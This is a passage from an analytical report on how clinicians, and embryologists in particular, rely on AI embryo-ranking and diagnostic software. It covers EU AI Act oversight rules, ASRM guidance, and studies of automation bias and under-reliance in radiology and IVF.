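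### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, deals with human oversight more directly. Article 14 requires companies to design systems that the law classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

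Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. The company must enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives recommendations for decisions that humans make, as embryo-ranking systems do. Under a separate article, a clinic or other organization that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

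These duties go further than the American labels because the company must consider how its product affects the person checking it, but they do not guarantee that anyone checks a particular score. A company could warn about automation bias in the manual and in training, and an embryologist could read the warning and keep accepting every top-ranked embryo. Whether such warnings would satisfy the law depends partly on technical standards for applying it, which were running late when the EU amended the law in 2026.

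Article 14 of the AI Act would apply to embryo software through the EU's rules on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI Act applies to such products together with the device rules, so embryo-ranking software that needs an outside assessment would have to meet both.

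The Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Among other changes, it narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant only for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or efficiency. This may matter for an AI feature inside an incubator, but it should matter less for ranking software that is itself a medical device.

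The Omnibus also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date, a year after the original deadline, applies to medical devices. Until then, a company selling embryo software in the EU does not have to comply with Article 14.

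The Omnibus weakened a duty that applies directly to clinics. The original law required organizations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Under the new wording, organizations have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller organizations. Training in AI could be as important as the software's design for an embryologist who has to judge when a score might be wrong.

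Article 14 may never apply in its current form to embryo software. During the negotiations, members of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. The campaign group Health Action International objected in its briefing *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would then keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it. The industry association MedTech Europe preferred a single set of requirements within the device rules. It reports that member states' governments in the Council successfully insisted on keeping both sets. However, the final text allows the European Commission to limit requirements in the AI Act where the device rules already give equivalent protection.

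The dispute has since moved to a reform of the device rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a law firm's update, describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make those rules the main framework for AI devices. The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană reports in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. These rules could affect clinics more directly than Article 14, which is mainly about design, but the committee's position is not yet law.

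### ASRM's two recommendations

In the United States, professional guidance could fill some of the gaps that the FDA leaves in clinical practice. In its 2026 opinion, ASRM treats AI as an adjunct and urges caution. It calls for randomized trials, or suitable alternatives, before clinics adopt AI, and warns about commercial pressure from AI companies and from clinics that advertise unproven benefits.

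Yet ASRM suggests that AI could let embryologists choose when to grade embryos or, preferably, leave grading entirely to the software. It adds that this may make grading more consistent and relieve embryologists of the pressure to make subjective judgments.

Both recommendations are defensible. Grading an embryo is a different task from choosing which one to transfer, so a laboratory could let software assign the grades while an embryologist makes the choice. Consistent grades might be a better basis for that choice than grades that vary between embryologists. Software could also spare embryologists a lot of repetitive work.

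The FDA's idea of adjunctive use depends on human grading. With all three cleared products, an embryologist is supposed to judge which embryos are suitable before the software helps to choose among them. If software also does the grading, it helps to decide which embryos are candidates as well as which candidate comes first. The embryologist can still reject the software's choice, but may have no assessment of their own to compare it with.

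ASRM says that the advantages of AI for grading are, for now, purely in laboratory workflow, and cites a trial in which AI made evaluating blastocysts almost ten times faster. An embryologist who grades every embryo before consulting the software, as CHLOE BLAST's instructions require, does not save that time. A laboratory gets most of the benefit only if the embryologist skips this independent grading, which is meant to catch the software's mistakes.

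ASRM is also too reassuring about the trial that failed to show that iDAScore was noninferior to standard grading. Its opinion says the trial showed no harm, but the pregnancy rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with AI, with a margin of error from 7.7 points lower to 4.3 points higher. That result is compatible with no harm, but also with a loss that patients would care about.

The opinion does not include a procedure for checking scores or recording overrides, and ASRM says the opinion is not the only approved standard of practice. Each laboratory therefore has to decide how much independent grading to keep.

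## Why clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice

How much a laboratory loses by dropping independent grading depends on how people respond to a machine's answer. Researchers have studied this mostly in radiologists, who also judge images, and in doctors who consult chatbots. They have found both automation bias, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, and under-reliance, in which they reject right advice. Giving clinicians the final decision protects patients only if they can tell good advice from bad, and both failures suggest that they often cannot.

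### How advice changes a judgment

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as when an embryologist chooses an embryo because of an inflated score. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, such as when an embryologist skips the video of a high-scoring embryo and misses an abnormal cell division.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The problem may have less to do with machines than the name suggests. The review cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

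People who see a number before they have made up their minds tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. They also have less reason to look for more evidence once they have an answer. Fatigue, interruptions and the time pressure of heavy caseloads reduce vigilance further, making clinicians more likely to leave advice unchecked.

Agreeing with the software is also less work than disagreeing. An embryologist who accepts the top-ranked embryo can move on to the next patient, whereas rejecting it requires a reason, which the embryologist may have to defend to the laboratory director if the transfer fails. Many transfers fail whichever embryo the clinic uses, so an embryologist who often overrides the software will eventually have many failures to explain.

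*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. It adds that giving reasons for the advice does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice more.

### Two measures of reliance

Two percentages describe how well a clinician uses advice. The first is the share of wrong advice they follow, and the second is the share of right advice they reject. A clinician who always agrees with the software follows 100% of its wrong advice and rejects 0% of its right advice.

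For a yes-or-no decision, these two shares and the AI's own accuracy determine how often the clinician ends up being right:

accuracy = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A clinician who follows half of its wrong advice corrects five of its ten mistakes. If they also reject 10% of its right advice, they get nine of those cases wrong and finish with 86 right, four fewer than the AI alone. To do better than the AI, they would have to reject fewer than five of its 90 right answers.

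If the same clinician would have been right in 80 cases without advice, the clinician did better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI would have done alone. Researchers could present that result as a success or a failure, depending on whether they compared it with the clinician alone or the AI alone.

The share of wrong advice followed also needs a baseline, because a clinician may make the same mistake without the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured one. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed the doctor its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8%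 if they could not. The difference of about 17 percentage points estimates the effect of the advice, but in a study of this size it could be due to chance.

### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but no such system existed. The first ten ratings were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the supposed AI rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%.

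These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without any. Right advice could account for part of the gap by raising their accuracy. Sánchez also points out that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient's care depended on the answers. But frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, and many of them kept agreeing with the system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

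Two smaller studies suggest that experience can give much stronger protection. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a supposed AI estimate of the cancer risk. The trainees then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or another scan. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table shows how often the trainees gave the right answer on the breast cases, and how often the readers rated a brain scan as clear when the AI's finding was false.

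| Study | Readers | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% (right advice) | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% (right advice) | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% (right advice) | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early trainees | 77.3% (right advice) | 45.3% |
| | Advanced trainees | 90.7% (right advice) | 89.3% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Inexperienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 23.3% |
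| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% (no AI) | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 63.3% |

The advanced trainees hardly reacted to wrong estimates, while the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study lost almost half of their accuracy. The task may explain the difference. The trainees read a description that already stated the important findings, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points off, so someone who knew the subject could see the mismatch. The advanced trainees did see it, and typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early trainees. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find the evidence as well as interpret it. However, ten trainees in each group are too few to measure precisely how much expertise protects against wrong advice.

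Experience seems to help less when the AI misses something. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often.

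The false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those mammograms with AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked as suspicious without AI. Only two did so with AI, although the software flagged three places. Those flags had low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

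In both sets of cases, the readers called fewer mammograms suspicious when they had AI. Some of the missed cancers may reflect this general shift rather than the missing flags. The readers also always read the mammograms without AI first, and Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they had little experience of using it. AI can also direct attention to the right place. In an experiment covered by RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate with AI and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions.

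Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation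 was probably larger.

Every physician in that trial had taken the course and had access to the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. A 2026 successor, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians who had also had AI training, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on the average verdict of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings showed them which advice to doubt, and the other group lacked that information. The physicians may have been willing to reject bad advice but unable to identify it.

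### Rejecting right advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite problem among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

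On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but did harm when radiologists were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two mistakes in how people combine evidence. In a simplified version of their model, a radiologist starts with their own odds that the patient has a disease and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence:

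final odds = own odds × (strength of AI evidence)^b

If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the correct value of b is 1. A higher value means the radiologist gives the AI too much weight, which is automation bias. A lower value means too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the AI's evidence is strong enough to multiply the odds by 16. The correct final odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. If b is one half, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and ends up at 50%.

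Clinicians also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. The AI reports evidence of the same strength because it has picked up the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the two as separate evidence reaches odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the probability should stay at 80% because the AI has added no new information.

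Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight cannot make its advice harmful, because a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. Double counting can make the advice harmful, because it makes people too sure of what they already believed. The model that best fits their data includes both mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations and also finds that they give AI too little weight.

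Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. This is awkward for anyone who regulates AI as an adjunct. The main objection is that the radiologists in the experiment were new to the tool and might have learned to use it better. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this objection has weight, since they find that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if the radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

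Doctors using a chatbot have also done worse than the chatbot alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six complex written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and the usual reference sources, and 74% for those with only the reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations. Only the last two count as rejecting right advice, because a physician who asks a poor question may never receive any.

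The Spanish simulation somewhat supports the idea that access was part of the problem. Its assistant displayed suggestions without waiting for the doctor to ask, and doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. However, the doctors working without the assistant were not allowed any reference sources, which made them a weaker comparison group than Goh's physicians.

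In routine practice, people's willingness to reject advice can change quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system as they read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The AI flagged suspected clots with a bright orange alert and moved those scans to the front of the queue. The radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

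The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or that they had stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation, and they cite pooled research in which AI systems of this kind detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of patients without one. The rejection rate alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because the right rate depends on how many flags are false. If the hospital's system was as accurate as those in the pooled research and 150 of every 1,000 patients scanned had a clot, it would raise 132 correct flags and 119 false ones. Radiologists ought then to reject almost half of its flags, and 12% would be far too low. If the system was much more accurate, 12% could be about right or even too high.

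Individual radiologists also differed widely, and the differences lasted for years. Some rejected half of the AI's flags while others accepted nearly all of them. They cannot all have been right, unless they saw very different patients. The researchers recorded how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the AI's alerts to see more. Radiologists who did this a moderate amount agreed with 91% of flags, compared with 81% for both those who hardly ever did it and those who did it most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hardly ever looked disagreed more because they bypassed the AI, while those who looked most disagreed more because they examined its findings closely. A clinic that recorded only how often its embryologists overrode a score could not tell these habits apart.

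### Losing the skill to check

A clinician can only catch the AI's mistakes if they can still do the task without it. The main evidence that this ability may fade is a 2025 study from four Polish endoscopy centers, which Sánchez reviews in detail. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen in real time. The study included only colonoscopies done without this software, in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using AI routinely.

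The 19 doctors in the study were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted procedures afterward. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

The study did not assign procedures at random, which is a serious weakness. After a center adopts AI, the patients who have a colonoscopy without it may differ from those who had one before, and the season or workload may have changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept their skill but become less watchful because they were used to waiting for a mark on the screen. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient.

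The result also has to be weighed against the benefit of using AI. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, also reviewed by Sánchez, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the software working might accept some loss of unaided skill for that gain. The trade-off is worse where the human's main job is to catch the software's errors, because that job depends on the skill that may be fading.

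### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that clinicians can work well with AI comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening program, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It compared AI-supported reading with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Sánchez reports that, among about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard method, with no increase in false alarms.

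Finding more cancers is not necessarily good for patients, since some would never have caused harm. The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and which the radiologists may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI was noninferior, though its lower rate could be due to chance. Of all the cancers found at screening or in the interval after it, radiologists with AI caught 80.5% at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

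This result is compatible with a strong automation bias. Suppose the software misses 15 of every 100 cancers, and this lowers the share of those 15 that radiologists catch by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment. Radiologists would then miss about five more cancers, but if the software's flags helped them find eight more among the other 85, they would still find about three more overall. Dratsch's and Taib's experiments included a large share of AI errors because the researchers wanted to see how people respond to them. Errors make up a much smaller share of the advice in a screening program, so the benefit of right advice can outweigh the harm of wrong advice.

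Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific place that the clinician can easily check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide whether it resembles a tumor, but a physician who gets a complete diagnosis from a chatbot has to redo much of the reasoning to check it. A model that is better than its users may therefore help them little. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both the mammography trial and Goh's result with GPT-4.

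Screening also provides feedback. When radiologists recall a woman, further tests usually show within weeks whether their suspicion was justified. A missed cancer may take a year or two to appear, but a national program can count these cases and compare them with the original readings.

The workload in MASAI fell by 44%. If the standard method involves two readings per mammogram, that leaves an average of about 1.1, so the software replaced the second radiologist for most women in the AI group. The trial showed that this arrangement worked at least as well as the old one, but it did not test whether the remaining radiologist was good at catching the software's mistakes.

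### Which findings should apply to embryo ranking

Embryologists are probably at least as likely to follow wrong advice, because a score of 9.1 does not point to anything in the image that they could check. Maresca and colleagues warn that embryologists and doctors may rely too much on AI rankings, particularly when a model seems highly accurate but is only partly interpretable. This over-reliance is more likely when embryos are nearly equal, because an embryologist with no clear preference has no judgment of their own to weigh against the score.

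Experience may protect embryologists less than it protects radiologists. An embryologist with 20 years' experience has a trained eye for blastocysts but has had little opportunity to learn when a score is wrong, because feedback comes weeks later and only for the embryo transferred. Embryologists can also come to trust software that doesn't improve their choices. If half of all good-looking blastocysts lead to a pregnancy, an embryologist who follows the software will see it succeed about half the time, even if it picks at random among them. A fall in overrides like the one in the American hospital system would therefore be weak evidence that embryologists had learned anything.

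Even when outcomes are known, clinicians who see one patient at a time can fail to notice that a system performs badly. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. An embryologist judging a ranking system from their own cases has much less evidence.

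Clinicians are also likely to count the same evidence twice. An embryologist who grades a blastocyst 4AA and then sees a high AI score may feel that two assessors have confirmed each other, but both assessments are based on the same visible features. The overlap is greater with iDAScore, because embryos that embryologists had discarded were counted as failures in its training. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, shows how agreement can reassure people without giving them new evidence. When the AI's output changed the trainees' confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

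Under-reliance should matter less in embryo ranking for now. The radiologists in Agarwal's study lost a lot of accuracy by underweighting an AI that was better than most of them. Embryo scores have so far performed about as well as embryologists, so a patient loses little on average when an embryologist ignores one. If the software became clearly better, embryologists who were used to overriding it would make worse choices for their patients.

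The Swedish result is the hardest to apply to embryo selection. Its radiologists could check what the AI had flagged, and researchers could count the cancers the radiologists missed. Neither is possible with a ranking of embryos. Researchers cannot even calculate the two measures of reliance directly, because advice to transfer a particular embryo is wrong only if another would have done better, and nobody can observe that.

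Researchers can try to estimate the missing outcomes. Maresca and colleagues describe a study that used multiple imputation, which fills in each unknown outcome several times, based on embryos with similar recorded features, and combines the results. The study estimated that ranking by AI would shorten the time to a live birth by 6.1% compared with ranking by conventional grades. The method assumes that embryos with similar records would have had similar outcomes, so the estimate will be inaccurate if embryologists passed over some of them because of something they saw but did not write down. Experiments with embryologists mostly avoid the problem by counting how often people change their choice after seeing a score, which measures the software's influence but not whether the change was for the better.

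## What embryologists do when shown an AI score

Researchers can get around the problem of unknown outcomes by building test cases from embryos whose outcomes they already know. They combine embryos from different patients into one set, ask embryologists to choose among them, then show the AI's scores and ask again. The set is artificial, since no patient had all of those embryos, but researchers can check each choice against the known outcomes.

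### Ninety questions with a known answer

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, tested 61 embryologists from 12 clinics. Each of the 90 questions showed pictures of four day-five embryos, one of which had led to a clinical pregnancy. The embryologists ranked the four by how likely each was to succeed, then ranked them again with a score from the researchers' own AI model next to each picture.

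The table shows how often the successful embryo ranked first. The last row gives the average number of transfers a patient would need to reach that embryo, calculated from how often it ranked first, second, third or last.

| | Chance | Embryologists alone | Embryologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 questions | 25% | 38% | 50% | 66% |
| 70 questions with embryos at the same stage | 25% | 32% | 44% | 60% |
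| 20 questions with embryos at any stage | 25% | 61% | 71% | 85% |
| Transfers needed (all questions) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The scores clearly helped. But on this test, the embryologists would have been right in 66% of cases instead of 50% if they had always accepted the AI's first choice.

Embryologists probably lose less accuracy in practice by not always following the AI, because its 66% on these questions was surprisingly high. Its AUC on a larger set of test images was 0.716. If the scores of good and bad embryos follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUC should find the one success among four embryos about 49% of the time. It would rarely reach 66% over 90 questions by luck alone. Kim and colleagues call the 66% similar to the model's accuracy on its test images, but that accuracy is for a different task, labeling one embryo at a time as a success or a failure. If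 the model would usually score closer to 49%, embryologists with AI already did as well as they usually would by always following it.

The test favored the model in other ways. The pictures came from the same seven clinics that had supplied its training images, though the model had not seen these ones. The embryologists had to judge unfamiliar still pictures with varying magnification and color, and could not refocus the microscope or look at an embryo from another angle. All of them found the task difficult to some degree. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the result. Hyung Min Kim has stock options in Kai Health, which developed the model, and Hye Jun Lee is a shareholder.

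### Following the score without judging it

Kim and colleagues gave each embryologist a trust level between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of disagreements with the AI in which the embryologist switched to the AI's choice. Junior embryologists, with five years' experience or less, averaged 0.58, and senior ones averaged 0.44. Embryologists with higher trust levels got more questions right.

Embryologists who followed the AI more often scored higher, mostly because the AI was right more often than they were. If the model had been less accurate than the embryologists, following it more often would have lowered their scores.

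Embryologists using good judgment would follow the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A rough calculation suggests that these embryologists did not. The juniors had 33.5 right answers out of 90 on their own, and the AI had 59. If the juniors had switched to the AI's answer in a random 58% of their disagreements, they would have closed about 58% of that gap and finished with about 48 right answers. They finished with 46.6. The same calculation predicts about 46 for the seniors, who scored 44.8. These are group averages, and embryologists may have changed some answers for other reasons, but neither group did better than it would have by choosing at random when to follow the AI.

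The embryologists also agreed with one another more after seeing the scores. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.53 among juniors and from 0.44 to 0.52 among seniors. The researchers present this as a benefit, and a patient does gain something if the choice of embryo depends less on who is working that day. But people who follow the same advice will agree even if the advice is bad. If the software had produced random scores and all 61 embryologists had followed them, they would have agreed perfectly with an accuracy of 25%.

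More agreement can weaken the laboratory's checks. An embryologist who is unsure about an embryo often asks a colleague. If both have seen the same score, the colleague is more likely to repeat the software's mistake than to catch it.

Kim's study also shows that not every changed answer can be attributed to the AI. Many of the embryologists answered the same 90 questions twice without AI, at least a month apart, and changed about a quarter of their answers. Some answers would therefore have changed in the AI round anyway, though probably less than a quarter, because that round came straight after the second unaided one and people could remember their answers.

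### When the AI is hardly better than the embryologist

Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos*, ran a similar test, but the right answer was a euploid embryo. Their system, ERICA, ranks blastocysts from a single picture of each. The researchers built simulated IVF cycles from embryos that had been through PGT-A, so they knew which were euploid, including those never transferred. Each cycle contained at least one euploid and one aneuploid embryo.

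Nineteen embryologists each assessed 20 to 150 cycles. They first ranked the embryos by eye, then saw whether ERICA rated each one optimal, good, fair or poor, and chose one to transfer. Before seeing ERICA's ratings, they ranked a euploid embryo first 49% of the time, compared with 52% for ERICA and 40% for random choice. On average, the embryologists would have needed 1.77 attempts to find a euploid embryo and ERICA 1.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

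Many embryologists at every level of experience changed their choice after seeing ERICA's ratings. Palmer and colleagues report that the choices did not get significantly better or worse, and they reject their own hypothesis that an experienced embryologist with AI would do better than either alone.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the analysis supports. The researchers defined a change for the better as a switch from an aneuploid embryo to a euploid one, and a change for the worse as the reverse. They use box plots to show how common each change was, but do not give the rates. The tests they report compare junior, intermediate and experienced embryologists with each other, and show no significant differences. Testing whether the advice helped would require comparing each embryologist's final choices with their first ones. The result is therefore best read as a lack of evidence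 for a benefit, not as evidence that there was none.

An embryologist who always followed ERICA would have gained three percentage points, compared with 28 in Kim's test. This may be why the same kind of advice seemed to help so much more in Kim's study. To gain more than three points from ERICA, the embryologists would have needed to recognize which of its ratings were wrong.

They had a much better chance to learn this than they would in a clinic, because the program showed them after each choice whether the embryo was euploid. If it wasn't, they had to try again. The study does not report whether choices improved with practice, which matters because Palmer and colleagues recommend the program as a training tool.

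Six of the authors hold stakes in IVF technology companies. Palmer works for IVF2.0, the company behind ERICA, and Chavez-Badiola is a cofounder and shareholder. They had a commercial reason to report that embryologists did better with their product, so the absence of that result is more credible than a positive result would have been.

### How much an embryologist could add

*Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* provides the best figures on what human judgment could contribute. In the study, 20 embryologists looked at 1,681 pairs of blastocysts without seeing the AI's scores. In each pair, one embryo had led to a pregnancy or a live birth and the other had failed. The embryologists picked the successful embryo 67.7% of the time on average, and the AI model, EMBRYOAID, did so 70.1% of the time. Several of the paper's authors work for MIM Fertility,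 which developed the model.

On average, an embryologist and the model disagreed on 294 pairs. The model was right on 167 of them and the embryologist on 127. Both were right on about 1,011 of the other pairs.

Suppose an embryologist makes a choice, sees the model's choice and has the final say. If they could always tell who was right, they would get 1,305 pairs right, or 77.6%. These are the 1,011 pairs where both chose correctly and the 294 where they disagreed. That is 7.5 percentage points better than the model alone, so there is a good case for keeping a human decision-maker who can recognize the model's mistakes. If they settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, they would get about 69% right, slightly worse than the model. To beat the model, they would have to settle more than 167 of the 294 disagreements correctly, or about 57%.

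Kim's results suggest that embryologists might not reach that threshold, but the two tests used different models and different people. The 20 embryologists didn't see the model's choices, so we don't know how well they would have settled these disagreements.

The researchers also took a majority vote of the 20 embryologists, working without AI, on every pair. The vote was right 69.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy. No clinic will ask 20 people about each embryo, so an AI score that performs about as well as the embryologists' pooled opinion, in a fraction of the time, could be useful even if it never beats them. It could also be largely redundant, because the model agreed with the majority on 86.4% of the pairs.

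*Embryo ranking agreement between embryologists and artificial intelligence algorithms* compares several AI systems with embryologists and reports that agreement between pairs of systems varied widely. Embryologists agreed with one another more than some of the systems did. The second opinion a patient gets may therefore depend on which system her clinic bought.

### When five embryologists agree and the AI does not

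ROVER, Alife's study of Embryo Predict, used 1,257 simulated patients, each represented by a panel of embryos drawn from 438 with known outcomes. Five embryologists each chose one embryo per panel without seeing the AI's score. They all made the same choice in about 65% of the panels, but the software chose a different embryo in 31% of those panels, or 255 in all. According to the FDA summary, the software's choices in those 255 panels had led to pregnancy 63.1% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the embryologists' choices.

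This suggests that when the choice affects the outcome, an embryologist who overrules the software with the full support of four colleagues is wrong more often than not, though there are several reasons to doubt it.

Alife used the same embryos in multiple panels. Each panel contained at least two embryos, so the average embryo appeared in about six panels or more. Suppose one embryo looks excellent but failed for a reason no picture could show. All five embryologists might choose it in every panel where it appears, and the study would then count its one failure six times. The software and the embryologists differed by 22 pregnancies across the 255 panels (161 against 139), so a few attractive embryos that happened to fail could account for most of the difference.

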